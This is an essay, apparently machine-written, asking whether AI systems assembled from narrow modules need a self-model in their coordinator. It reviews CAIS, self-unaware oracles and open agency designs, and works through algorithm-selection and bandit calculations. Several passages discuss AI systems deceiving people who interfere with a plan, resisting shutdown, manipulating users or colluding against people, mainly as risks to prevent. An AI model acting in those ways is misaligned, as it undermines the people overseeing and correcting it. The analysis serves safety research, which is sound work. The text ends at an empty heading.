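# Does Combining Narrow AI Modules Move Self-Modeling into the Coordinator?

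## Narrow components, coordinators and self-models

A modular AI system does broad work by combining narrow parts. Each part performs one bounded kind of task, such as translating text or drawing charts, and something else decides which parts to use and in what order. Some AI safety researchers prefer this arrangement to a single general-purpose agent, partly because a narrow part can do its job without any information about itself. It is less clear that the whole system can work without information about itself.

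Suppose the manager of a shoe retailer uploads a sales report in Portuguese and asks for a chart of growth by region, with English labels. A translation model, a calculator and a plotting program can do this together. None of them holds any information about itself. The calculator, for example, has no record that it is a calculator, or that it can do division but can't translate Portuguese. Something still has to determine that these three components are enough. If the manager also asks why sales fell in the north, they are no longer enough, but nothing in any of them detects this, and the plotting program will still draw whatever chart the figures allow.

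The coordinator (engineers also say "orchestrator" or "router") is whatever splits a request, assigns the pieces to components and combines the results. Assigning a piece to a component is called delegation. In the simplest version, a programmer decides in advance that three components are enough and writes a script that runs them in a fixed order: translate, calculate, plot. But nobody can write a script in advance for every request that a general assistant will receive, so some of these choices have to be made while the system runs. The dispute is over what information those choices require, and whether a system that holds that information thereby has a model of itself.

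### Comprehensive AI Services

The best-known plan for building general capability out of bounded parts is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), proposed by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues against the habit of picturing advanced AI as one agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites its own code, and offers CAIS as an alternative.

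Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defines the term more tightly in his summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019). He says a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. Translation is the standard example, since the job ends when the system returns the translated text. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report describes a hypothetical future Google Translate that outdoes every human translator and handles puns across languages, but remains a translation app.

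The bounds apply to the task and the resources, but not to knowledge. Drexler would let a translation system draw on psychology, history and chemistry at a superhuman level, since all of that improves translation. An agent with an open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, which safety researchers call convergent instrumental goals because they help with almost any goal. Drexler's case for safety is that a system whose job ends when it returns a paragraph gains nothing from them. He adds that capabilities outside the task use computing power, so developers who optimize hard for a cheap, good translator will tend to remove them.

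Shah was not fully persuaded. He said the standard worry concerns systems that keep learning or planning while in use, and he thought the report did not engage with it. He also expected a single agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build one, because systems trained as a whole have usually beaten systems assembled from parts.

Drexler attributes generality to the collection of services, since no single service is general. One of these services develops new services. If no existing component can explain a regional fall in sales, a development service can train one or assemble one from existing components. On this view, general capability is "a pool of functionality" and not a thing or an agent. The word "comprehensive" describes this breadth of capability, as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence".

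Drexler lists coordination as one more service, in which some providers combine and direct others. He thought that the knowledge needed to manage specialists overlaps only a little with the knowledge needed to do their work. His example was a chemical-processing business, where someone has to manage organic chemists, mechanical engineers and accountants. He also cited a 2017 machine translation system in which a managerial component sends fragments of each sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. Those networks developed their specialties in training, without anyone assigning them.

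That argument covers knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or French grammar. It leaves open how much a coordinator has to know about the components it coordinates, including which are reliable at what and which jobs none of them can do. This question matters more as the coordinator improves. Drexler writes that a fully developed CAIS would include a service that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface and behaves much as people had expected a well-aligned general agent to behave. He also warned that coupled services might together develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and he left the conditions for avoiding it to further study.

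The services picture has held up in some respects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps the central idea that intelligence is a resource people can steer through structured workflows. In the 2019 report, however, Drexler did not anticipate that one general language model can fill dozens of service roles with little more than a change of instructions between them. So a model instructed to act only as a translator is doing a narrow job, but its training may have left it with a good deal of information about what it is.

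### Why anyone wants components that are ignorant of themselves

A service could satisfy all of Drexler's bounds and still contain a detailed description of itself. The case for leaving that description out comes from a different proposal, Byrnes's (2019) *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post he labelled preliminary brainstorming. It describes an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". That model attaches no special flag to the system, any part of it, or anything the system causes.

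Byrnes illustrates this by supposing that the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and that its training data include news stories about an AI project there. Its world model will then contain the machine and the project, but not the fact that the project is the system doing the modeling. Byrnes compares this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", and contends that no amount of third-person information adds up to a first-person perspective.

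People would use such an oracle by asking it for predictions. For example, they might have it search its world model for the least improbable scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years, then try the therapies in that scenario. Byrnes thought this was safe because a system can manipulate its users or protect itself from shutdown only if it plans through the effects of its own outputs on the world. He reasoned that it cannot start such a plan if nothing in its world model marks any output as its own. He suggested that engineers might even enforce this formally by keeping variables about the world separate from variables about the program's own operation.

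A system can be self-ignorant in this sense and still know a great deal about the system it happens to be. After its first success, newspapers would report widely on the famous oracle in Mexico, and the system would model that oracle as it models anything else, perhaps even from its source code. If asked next about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that scientists in Mexico will consult their oracle. Its answer would then depend on its rough forecast of the oracle's answer. Byrnes thought this was unlikely to cause trouble, but as a precaution he recommended asking for cures found by people with no access to AI oracles.

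Shah replied in the comments that such an oracle would probably be safe, but that nobody knows how to build one. He expected ordinary training for prediction to produce a self-model in at least two of Byrnes's three example designs, because information about a system's own effects often helps it predict the world.

Byrnes conceded that he was wrong about his first example, an idealized predictor with unlimited computing power. Such a machine selects a prediction program, and that program might well represent itself. He kept the goal and continued to look for a more rigorous version.

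Another commenter doubted that self-ignorance provides as much safety as Byrnes supposed, since evolution has no self-model and has still produced organisms that preserve themselves and acquire resources very efficiently. Byrnes replied by distinguishing stumbling on a useful action and repeating it, as bacteria do, from choosing an action because one foresees its result. He considered foresight about real-world effects the unusually dangerous ability, and argued that it requires both a world model and information about one's own place in it. This seems right, but it means that self-ignorance protects against scheming and not against every harmful side effect of optimization.

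Byrnes limited his proposal to question-answering. In a footnote, he wrote that a self-unaware *agent*, one that acts and observes the results, would immediately start to model itself and adjust its behavior to that model, barring some trick he had not thought of. A coordinator that calls a component, inspects the result and decides what to call next looks much more like that agent than like an oracle that answers once and stops. Byrnes's oracle was also not narrow, and he expected large predictive models to leave "little narrow AI services in the dust". This design therefore takes its bounded components from Drexler and its self-unawareness from Byrnes, but neither of them endorsed combining the two.

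Combining narrow components is still appealing. Shah's doubt was about a single system with a rich model of the entire world, including itself. A calculator has no model of itself, and nobody has to work to keep it that way. If many components like that could together provide broad capability, nobody would have to work out how to build a highly capable predictor whose world model leaves out the predictor. However, the coordinator might still need a model of itself or develop one.

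### Four things a coordinator might hold

In the shoe retailer's case, "the coordinator knows what the system can do" might mean at least four things, some of which require more than others.

The least demanding is a *list of components*, much like a phone directory. It might name a translation model, a calculator and a plotting program, with a line on what each accepts and returns.

The coordinator might also hold *predictions of each component's success*. For example, it might predict that the translation model will do well on printed Portuguese and badly on handwriting, or that the plotting program will fail on one request in ten. These predictions may come from a record of past calls or from training, and may be stored in a readable table or in a neural network's weights.

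Next is an *estimate of what the whole set can and cannot do*. With this estimate, the coordinator can identify the question about falling sales as one that no available component or combination of components can answer. Multiplying the components' predicted success rates is accurate only if their failures are independent. In that case, three components that succeed on 95, 99 and 90 percent of their tasks would form a chain that succeeds about 85 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90). But failures are often not independent. For example, a mistranslated column heading can lead the calculator to do correct arithmetic on the wrong column. The result also depends on how well the coordinator divided the work, so an accurate estimate has to allow for the coordinator's own mistakes.

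The last is a *representation that this set is itself*. The coordinator, or the system as a whole, holds the estimate and also represents that it is the system doing the estimating. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexical, because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. A town map can show every street correctly and still lack the dot that marks "you are here". Similarly, Byrnes's oracle, after its week in the newspapers, has a model of itself but does not represent that it is the system being modeled.

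The component list and the success predictions are capability models, meaning stored or learned information that predicts how well each component will do on a given kind of task. The bare list is a crude capability model, since it predicts only that the calculator will handle sums and nothing else. A representation that identifies this set of components as the system itself is an indexical self-model. People disagree about whether the estimate for the whole set is also a self-model. In the broad sense, a self-model is a system's representation of its own abilities, limits or state, which it uses in choosing what to do. The estimate seems to fit that description if the system includes both the coordinator and the components, but if the system is the coordinator alone, most of the estimate describes tools outside it, and only the allowance for the coordinator's own mistakes describes the system.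 The right boundary depends on the criteria for a self-model, which need a separate argument.

### The relocation claim

The objection to building general capability from parts that don't model themselves is that self-modeling removed from the components must reappear in the coordinator or in the system as a whole. We will call this the relocation claim. It closely resembles the AI researcher Richard Ngo's objection to Drexler that combined services would need a knowledgeable overseer.

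The claim that self-modeling moves into the coordinator treats two questions as one. The first is whether a coordinator needs knowledge of its components at all. Perhaps it cannot assign work sensibly without predicting which components will succeed, or perhaps it can get by with trial and error plus a checker, a test of whether an output is correct, regardless of which component produced it. The second is whether such knowledge, where a coordinator has it, is a self-model. The claim holds only if the answer to both is yes. Someone can accept that every competent coordinator carries a detailed table of its components' success rates but deny that the table is about the coordinator. On that view, only knowledge of tools has moved into the coordinator.

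The two questions call for different evidence. An experimenter can test the first by withholding the information from a coordinator and seeing whether its performance drops. That kind of measurement won't settle the second by itself, because the answer depends partly on what counts as a self-model. The stakes also differ, because the dangers that worried Byrnes, manipulation and resistance to shutdown, depend on a system representing its own outputs as its own. An indexical self-model might bring those dangers back, while a table of success rates would not obviously do so.

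If "must" is meant strictly, one capable system that coordinates self-ignorant components without any self-model would refute the claim. A weaker version is that self-modeling tends to come back because coordinators that have it perform better. That counterexample would not refute the weaker version, which could still concern anyone hoping to keep such systems self-ignorant under commercial pressure.

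## The argument that combined services need a knowledgeable overseer

Ngo published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* in January 2019, after months of conversations with Drexler. He accepted that AI services would be able to take over most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system that could do nearly all of them. But he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that it is hard to combine weak ones into a system that competes with a unified agent.

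### What the overseer would have to know

Ngo first argued that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. His example was the post he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold such an understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays. The shoe retailer's sales report is easier to split because the calculator can work from the translation model's finished table alone.

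Ngo objected to the idea of modules whose roles and connections people specify, or at least understand. He did not deny that advanced AI might be modular. Systems trained end to end (as a whole, on the final result) were already outperforming systems divided by hand on fairly simple tasks. Drexler can't allow modules with unknown roles, because his plan depends on each service having a specific, known task. Without that condition, Ngo pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

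Even when tasks can be split up, people use mostly the same mental faculties for all of them. If many services turn out to need similar faculties, it is more efficient to build those once, in one system, especially if that system can pick up new tasks as quickly as people do. Ngo thought the result would be the general agent that safety researchers worry about, rather than a service. Some of this merging has happened, since one language model now fills many service roles. In his later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler nonetheless thought his abstract model still fitted well. Whatever the coordinator does, merging is a problem for anyone who wants components without self-models, because nobody can assume that a system doing the work of fifty services lacks a self-model, as they can with a calculator.

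Ngo then supposed that neither problem arises and that engineers have many bounded modules that work well. He wrote that combining them for new tasks would still be difficult and would "require a broad understanding of the world". He called the service trained to do this an overseer, and thought it might be dangerous because an overseer with its own goals could use the modules to pursue them. His argument depends on his stated assumption that, for most complex tasks, some combination of the modules performs well. If that is false, people will build AI some other way. So a misdirected overseer could do more with the modules if Drexler's plan works well.

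Ngo granted that many services can be bounded and myopic, meaning that training rewards them only for their performance in the current episode. But an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale has to carry out and monitor complex plans, so it would probably need arbitrarily long episodes as well as superhuman planning and knowledge of the world. For example, if it manages a three-year drug trial, a score given after an hour is a poor measure of how well it did.

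Ngo offered these points as personal opinions, and the claim about broad understanding is the weakest of them. People have often overestimated how much general ability a job requires. Ngo himself started from this observation two years later in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, noting that AI systems far less general than people had expected had solved several of the field's grand challenges, including chess. But an overseer's tasks would lack the fixed rules of chess, so the precedent is only limited evidence against his earlier claim.

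### Whether the overseer can itself be divided

Shah replied in the comments under Ngo's post that services can have broad understanding and still be bounded, as Drexler's translation example shows. He argued that a long-term goal makes a service dangerous. He agreed that an overseer with long-term goals would be dangerous, but said people could still monitor which services it called for which tasks and limit the information each service received.

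Shah's reply reasonably answers Ngo's worry about what an overseer might want. It does not address the relocation claim, which is about what a coordinator knows, because it places no limit on that knowledge.

Ngo had guessed that Drexler would say the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, Ngo wrote, the real disagreement would be over how competitive that decomposition is. Shah said he would make the same argument. Ngo added that arbitrary tasks might need arbitrarily long time horizons, but he thought this probably depended on decomposability too. Shah agreed that decomposability was the main point of disagreement.

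Shah had considered a small version of such a divided overseer in the discussion of his own summary of Drexler's report. A plan maker thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Both are bounded, but together they are generally intelligent. Shah first said that the pair would not have convergent instrumental goals. Wei Dai, another participant in AI safety debates, asked why a bounded planner told to cure cancer could not produce a plan that included deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded the point. The instrumental goals would then belong to the plan and not to the service that wrote it, which he felt was easier to deal with, although he couldn't say exactly why. One practical difference is that people can read the plan before anything executes it. The example clearly shows that two services can together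 produce something with a property neither was built to have. That property was a set of goals, however, and it does not follow that self-models behave in the same way.

Drexler and Shah disagreed about how competitive a divided system would be, in emails that Shah later posted. Drexler expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and thought this was due to the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that it reflected the limits of human minds. He expected an integrated system to do better at any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size, though he agreed that a collection of services would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Two years later he wrote that he expected structured systems to perform the most complex tasks at any given time. As resources grew, integrated systems would replace them on those tasks,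 and structured systems would move on to harder ones. If he is right, coordinators will keep working on the newest tasks, where there is the least experience of what each component can do.

Drexler also answered more generally that some mechanism must integrate different skills inside a unified agent, and presumably the same mechanism could integrate separate services. In his report, he describes the idea of a single general agent as hiding this coordination, not removing it. That seems right, and it limits what the relocation claim can show. If coordinating many skills requires a self-model, a unified agent needs one too. Modular designs would then lose a safety advantage, but that would not be a reason to prefer a unified agent.

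### Powerful components in separate roles

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of catastrophic risk from AI, presents a harsher form of Ngo's trade-off in a July 2022 post. He discusses other researchers' safety plans through dialogues with imaginary versions of them, and warns that he is probably misunderstanding some of the plans. The imaginary Drexler proposes splitting AI into "siloed services", none of which pursues goals over the future. Soares replies that either the separated AIs miss what makes intelligence powerful and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of alignment, which is how to direct a highly capable system at what people intend.

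Soares described the post as a window into his thinking, not a full argument, and he gave little support for the dilemma. He expected the services to be irrelevant because he thought systems outside the silos would rapidly gain ability and end the world before people with siloed systems could prevent it. He didn't say which silo would hold the general intelligence. If it is Ngo's overseer, the obvious candidate, then the second half of the dilemma implies that general intelligence moves into the overseer, but not that self-models do.

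The real Drexler answered in a comment that Soares had confused the services model with a separate argument, that people can readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. In that argument, collusion is fragile under conditions that are quite natural to arrange, even if no one limits the systems' intelligence. Drexler thought that deliberately making the systems different could almost guarantee that they fail to cooperate against people. In another comment, he answered the charge of irrelevance by arguing that systems others call weak could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks, all within fixed limits on time and resources. He would use them to build strong physical defences before more dangerous systems arrive.

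Drexler (2023) gave a fuller alternative, the open agency model, which he contrasted with a single agent that both plans and acts. People state a goal as a prompt. Several generative models propose plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare the proposals and help people choose. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors check the results and guide revisions. He thought this suited work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where an organization would already separate planning from management and auditing. For driving a car or playing a board game, a single agent may be efficient and harmless.

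The open agency model divides the overseer's job among several parties, as Shah's reply required, but it does not keep those parties narrow. Drexler cautioned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles. This is a good answer to Soares, because the system can contain as much intelligence as anyone wants. Its safety comes from separate roles, limits on each task and outside checks, none of which requires any part to be ignorant of itself. The open agency model therefore gives little help to a designer who wants self-ignorant components, even if it would guard against some of the same dangers.

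A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* doubted that the contrast with unified agents was so sharp, because future "unitary" systems would probably also have several components and write out their plans. The commenter added that a written plan is not enough to make either kind of system safe.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple under the pen name davidad, proposes a related design with a visible coordinator. A top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and delegates detailed work to short, time-limited policies, setting the reward function for each. The top-level policy might run for decades, so it has the long horizon that worried Ngo. To make it safe, Dalrymple relied on formal verification, which mathematically checks the policy's behavior against a model of the world and a specification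 of what must not happen. When he discussed Soares's dilemma, he accepted that one part of such a system would contain a great deal of general intelligence, and he put that intelligence in the part that these checks constrain.

In a footnote, davidad considered basing the design on a theory in which an agent reasons about itself as part of the physical world. He rejected this for a stopgap system, partly because he expected the resulting policies to have "situated awareness" and to fail conservative safety requirements. He preferred to fix the boundary between agent and world in advance, with rules for how the two connect, and thought this would also be easier to compute. His view is the opposite of the relocation claim, since the planner would delegate on a very large scale and he considers an indexical self-model avoidable. But nobody had built the planner, and he has since marked the draft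 as largely outdated, so it is evidence only of what one designer thought possible.

### The relocation claim as a chain of premises

None of these texts sets out the relocation claim in full. With the gaps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A broadly capable system receives tasks for which nobody has written a script.
2. If its components are narrow, something in the system must divide each such task and assign the parts while the system runs.
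3. Doing this well requires broad knowledge of the world and an ability to plan.
4. It also requires predictions of which components will succeed at which parts, and of what the whole set cannot do.
5. These predictions describe the system's own abilities, because the components and the coordinator together make up the system.
6. A system that represents its own abilities and uses the representation in choosing what to do has a self-model.
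7. Therefore a broadly capable system built from self-ignorant components has a self-model, in its coordinator or in the system as a whole.

The first three premises come from Ngo, who presents them less formally. Drexler could accept the first two, since he includes coordination among the services. The remaining premises are a reconstruction. Ngo says the overseer needs world knowledge, planning and monitoring, but he never writes "self-model" or says that it must predict how well each module will do. He doesn't need to, because he concludes only that a goal-oriented overseer could use the modules for its own goals.

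Written out this way, the argument does not need the premise that Ngo defended most directly, which is that the overseer needs world knowledge and planning. The conclusion still follows from the other five premises. A coordinator might understand the shoe trade thoroughly without knowing that the plotting program fails on one request in ten. Each prediction requires knowledge of both the task's demands and the component, and world knowledge helps only with the first. So even if Ngo is right about the overseer's understanding of the world, most of the relocation claim remains to be argued.

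An older engineering literature comes closest to the missing step. Landauer and Bellman's *Self-modeling Systems* (2001) described how to build systems with complete models of themselves, down to a very low level of detail. Landauer and Bellman said they believed such models were essential for effective autonomy. They built on Wrappings, their own framework for combining software, in which a knowledge base records which resource suits which problem in which context. Programs called problem managers use those records to coordinate the work. The knowledge base is a capability model. Their 2015 paper, *System Development at Run Time*, went further and used a system's models as the code it runs, so that the model and the working system are the same thing.

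They explicitly linked autonomy to self-modeling almost two decades before Ngo's post. But they argue that an autonomous system should have a self-model, not that a coordinator built without one would acquire it, and they described their own as the product of careful engineering. A complete model of a system is also far more than a table of success rates, so the effort it took them is little evidence of how easily a cruder self-model might arise.

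Another argument for the same conclusion combines a point of Ngo's with one of Byrnes's. Ngo's overseer monitors its plans over long episodes, so it acts, observes what happened and acts again. Byrnes expected that kind of agent to start modeling itself. This argument does not require the overseer to know anything about its components, and it could apply to a coordinator with only one. It also leads more directly to the kind of self-model that Byrnes feared, because the overseer has to distinguish the effects of its own actions from everything else that happens. Neither Ngo nor Byrnes combined the two points, and Byrnes's is a remark in a footnote, not a result.

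### What assigns work inside a divided overseer

If the overseer is itself made of services, something has to assign work among them. If that is another overseer made of services, its services need the same thing, so the division seems never to end.

Dividing coordinators into services can end if the choices get simpler at each level. Suppose a coordinator manages a thousand components, and engineers divide it into four services that propose plans, criticize them, execute the chosen one and monitor the results. Although the components can combine in more ways than anyone could list, the four services can run in the same order every time. A programmer can write that order as a fixed script, which needs no coordinator of its own. The open agency model has roughly this form.

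People can also occupy the top level. Ngo expected competition to push them out, because there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. Shah thought people would stay in the loop for nearly all important decisions, much as he follows Google Maps but checks that it hasn't sent him down a closed road. Ngo replied that this amounts to letting the AI act freely while a person stands ready to stop it. If Ngo is right, a human at the top formally ends the regress but does little of the assigning.

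Shah suggested another possibility by comparing Drexler's plan to iterated amplification, a proposed method in which a system repeatedly splits a question into smaller ones until a basic system can answer each. The same splitter can work at every level, so the method doesn't need an endless series of different overseers. But the splitter has to recognize when a question is small enough to hand over, which means predicting what the basic system can do.

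So the regress does not defeat Shah's reply, but stopping it does not remove the need for knowledge of the components. With the fixed script, the service that writes the plans needs that knowledge, since a plan that begins with translating a report is useless if no available component can translate. Engineers could spread this knowledge further by giving each component a critic that predicts only that component's success, so that no single part holds an estimate for the whole set. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* similarly argues that separate components can supply the different features of an agent, and that some systems could provide useful plans without having goals. The words "in the system as a whole" are meant to extend the relocation claim to scattered knowledge. Whether many separate predictions that are never combined amount to a representation of the system depends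 on what counts as a self-model.

### Which premises depend on evidence

General assistants plainly receive unscripted tasks in ordinary use. Whether they need something to assign the parts depends partly on design, because a system might let components bid for work or match tasks to them automatically, with no central coordinator.

How much world knowledge an overseer needs is an empirical question, and so is Ngo's prediction that services will merge. One commenter on Shah's summary proposed testing the prediction by training two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, with connections between their inner layers, and seeing whether training strengthens those connections. Strong connections would suggest that the tasks share useful processing, while weak ones would support Drexler's view that such links are sparse. In the 2019 exchange, both sides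 argued mostly from trends and analogies. Ngo pointed to human evolution and the success of end-to-end training, while Shah and Drexler pointed to how engineers had developed earlier technologies.

The most important premise is that assigning work requires predictions of success. Even if some coordinators can do without such predictions, others may work better with them, and how much the predictions help depends on the harm a failed attempt does. If a checker can recognize a good translation, a coordinator can send the Portuguese report to every translation model it has and keep whichever result passes. But it can't try several models on a chemical synthesis if the first attempt uses up the only sample.

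## What theory says must be known to assign work

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) set out the general problem of assigning work among programs, long before anyone proposed building AI out of services. It starts with a set of tasks and a set of algorithms that can attempt them. Each task has features that a program can measure before attempting it, and a performance measure scores how well an algorithm does on a task. The problem is to find a map from features to algorithms that picks the best algorithm for each task.

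In the shoe retailer's case, the features of the sales report might be its language and whether the text is printed or handwritten. The algorithms are the available translation models, and the performance measure might be the share of column headings translated correctly. *ASlib* (2015), a library of test problems for selection methods, defines the best map as the one with the highest average performance over the distribution of tasks.

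Such a map requires little information beyond relative performance. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), a survey of the field, notes that predicting exact performance usually matters less than identifying the best algorithm. The map doesn't depend on how any algorithm works, because most methods learn it by running the candidates on sample tasks and recording the scores. Nothing in Rice's formulation describes the selector either. The closest thing is an addition in *ASlib*, which counts the resources used to measure the features as part of performance, but an engineer can account for those resources without the selector representing them.

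The difficult part is choosing the features, which Rice called "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the problem. According to the survey, there is little hope of finding even a good map if the sample tasks are unrepresentative or the features don't separate tasks that suit different algorithms. This is a serious limit for a general assistant, because many of its tasks are ones nobody thought to sample.

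### Two components, then a thousand

Suppose 60 percent of tasks are type X and 40 percent are type Y. Component A succeeds on 90 percent of X tasks and 30 percent of Y tasks. Component B succeeds on 40 percent of X tasks and 80 percent of Y tasks. A coordinator that always uses A solves 66 percent of all tasks (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). If it sends X tasks to A and Y tasks to B, it solves 86 percent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8). The capability model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points here, and it can consist of just the rule "X to A, Y to B", without the components' success rates.

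A coordinator with a perfect checker can call A, check the output, and call B only if A has failed. If the two components fail independently, this solves 94 percent of X tasks (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) and 86 percent of Y tasks (1 − 0.7 × 0.2), which is 90.8 percent overall. A fails on 34 percent of tasks, so the coordinator makes 1.34 calls per task on average. Without a capability model, it still solves more tasks than a coordinator that chooses by type and has no checker.

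If the coordinator also has the map from task types to components, it can call the better component for each task first. That first call fails on 10 percent of X tasks and 20 percent of Y tasks, so the average falls to 1.14 calls.

| How the coordinator works | Tasks solved | Average calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls A | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chooses by type, no checker | 86% | 1.00 |
| Calls A, then B if A fails the check | 90.8% | 1.34 |
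| Calls the better component for the type, then the other if needed | 90.8% | 1.14 |

With a perfect checker, the capability model saves a fifth of a call per task but doesn't solve any more tasks. It isn't worth using if identifying a task's type takes more work than it saves. Even the fixed order of A before B contains a little information, since a coordinator that chose the order by coin toss would need more calls, averaging 1.39 per task.

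The 90.8 percent figure depends on the components failing independently. If the weaker component for each type never solves a task that the stronger one fails, calling both solves only 86 percent, the same as choosing by type with one call. Language models trained on similar text probably share many of their mistakes, so the advantage of trying everything may often be smaller than the table suggests.

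The number of components matters more. Suppose only one of 1,000 components can do a particular task. A coordinator that tries them in random order makes 500.5 calls on average ((1 + 1,000) / 2), because the right one is equally likely to be at any position. Predictions that narrow the field to ten unranked candidates reduce the average to 5.5 calls. At one cent per call, the task costs about five dollars without predictions and about five cents with them. The predictions aren't strictly necessary, since blind trial eventually succeeds, but few people would use a system that costs about 90 times as much as its competitor.

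### Tasks that nothing in the set can do

The retailer's question about why sales fell in the north is neither type X nor type Y. Suppose a tenth of all requests are like this, call them type Z, and keep the same mix of X and Y among the rest. A coordinator that tries A and then B makes two calls on every Z request, and both fail. It averages 1.41 calls over all requests. Choosing the better order for X and Y reduces the average to 1.23, and also declining Z requests immediately reduces it to 1.03. In this example, knowing which requests neither component can handle saves slightly more calls than knowing which component is better at which type.

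With a pool of 1,000 components, impossible tasks take the most calls, because a coordinator without predictions can rule out a task only after every component has failed. That takes 1,000 calls, about twice the average for a task that one component can do. If combinations count too, the pool can form a billion ordered chains of three, more than any coordinator will try. A fixed limit on calls shortens the search without any capability model, but many possible tasks will then go undone. Twenty random calls would find the one capable component only 2 percent of the time.

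Without a checker, a coordinator that chooses by type and guesses on Z requests returns wrong results for 22.6% of all requests. If it declines the Z requests instead, this falls to 12.6%.

Declining a task takes more information than choosing a component for it. To choose between A and B, the coordinator only needs to know which is more likely to succeed. To decline, it needs at least a rough estimate of their success rates, because a component that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may still be the best one available. If success is worth v and a call uses resources worth c, a call with success probability p is worthwhile only when p × v is greater than c. So the premise that a coordinator must predict what its components can do is more plausible when some tasks are impossible or require a lot of resources to attempt. Rice's problem doesn't include the option to decline, because some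 algorithm always gets the task.

### What it costs to learn the predictions

A coordinator that starts without predictions can learn them from experience, but it fails some tasks while it learns. Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem. A player has K slot machines, or "arms", and plays one in each of T rounds, seeing only the payoff from that machine. For a coordinator, the arms are components and the rounds are tasks. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a working router for language models that is a contextual bandit, meaning that it also receives a description of each request before choosing. The router's reward combines quality, cost and penalties for operational problems.

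The usual measure of loss is regret, the expected number of successes lost compared with always playing the best arm. Let μ* be the success rate of the best arm and μ(a) the success rate of arm a. The gap, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is how much worse arm a is. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives this upper bound for two standard methods:

R(T) ≤ Σ O(log T) / Δ(a)

Here R(T) is the regret after T rounds, the sum runs over every arm with a positive gap, and O(log T) means at most a constant times the logarithm of T. One of the two methods, UCB1, always plays the arm whose success rate could plausibly be highest given the results so far, so it keeps returning to arms it has rarely tried.

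On X tasks, the gap between A and B is 0.5. After 10,000 tasks the natural logarithm is about 9.2, so the bound is only about 18 lost successes, multiplied by the constant. With 999 inferior components at the same gap, the bound exceeds 18,000, which is more than the number of tasks, so it guarantees nothing yet. Another standard result is that no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT) on every problem with K components and T tasks. Leaving out constants, this is about 141 lost successes for two components and 10,000 tasks, and about 3,160 for a thousand components and the same number of tasks.

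These figures are for a single type of task. They grow roughly 50-fold for a coordinator that learns about 50 types separately, although good features let it apply what it learns about one type to another. It can also learn about several components at once if their results are related. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) derives bounds in which a smaller number, α, replaces the number of models, K, in the leading term when results from one model carry information about others. If the models fall into a few families with similar strengths, α can be far below K.

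Always using one default component would avoid having to learn which one to use, but it often performs poorly. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) compared 11 language models on a shared set of prompts and found that none was the best more than a third of the time. Regret also depends on the kind of feedback. If a learner with K components can check only m of its T results, earlier work cited in that paper gives regret of order T√(log K / m) when each check shows how every component would have done, and T√(K log K / m) when it shows only how the chosen one did. With a thousand components, seeing only the chosen one's result makes the bound about 32 times larger.

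Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically for every consistent policy, which roughly means one whose regret grows slowly on every problem. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) extended the bound to a broader class of policies, but showed that it can fail for policies that meet only a much weaker standard. Some such condition is necessary, because a player who always picks arm 1 has no regret if arm 1 is the best. Similarly, a coordinator with the right component written into its code needs no predictions. The lower bounds apply only to coordinators that must do well whatever their components are like.

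A little advance knowledge about the whole set can help a lot. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) shows that total regret can stay below a fixed limit forever if the player knows the best arm's success rate and a minimum gap between it and the others, even without knowing which arm is best. Knowing only the minimum gap isn't enough. Similarly, a coordinator that knows that some component in its pool succeeds nine times in ten, and that all the others are clearly worse, can stop searching when it finds a component that good.

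All of these methods require the coordinator to find out whether its choices succeeded. Predictions are most valuable when results are hard to check, but the coordinator also learns least from experience in those cases. Engineers can get around this by checking results carefully once, in advance. *OrcaRouter* first trains on results from every model, then is either frozen or keeps learning from the models it chooses.

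### The good regulator theorem

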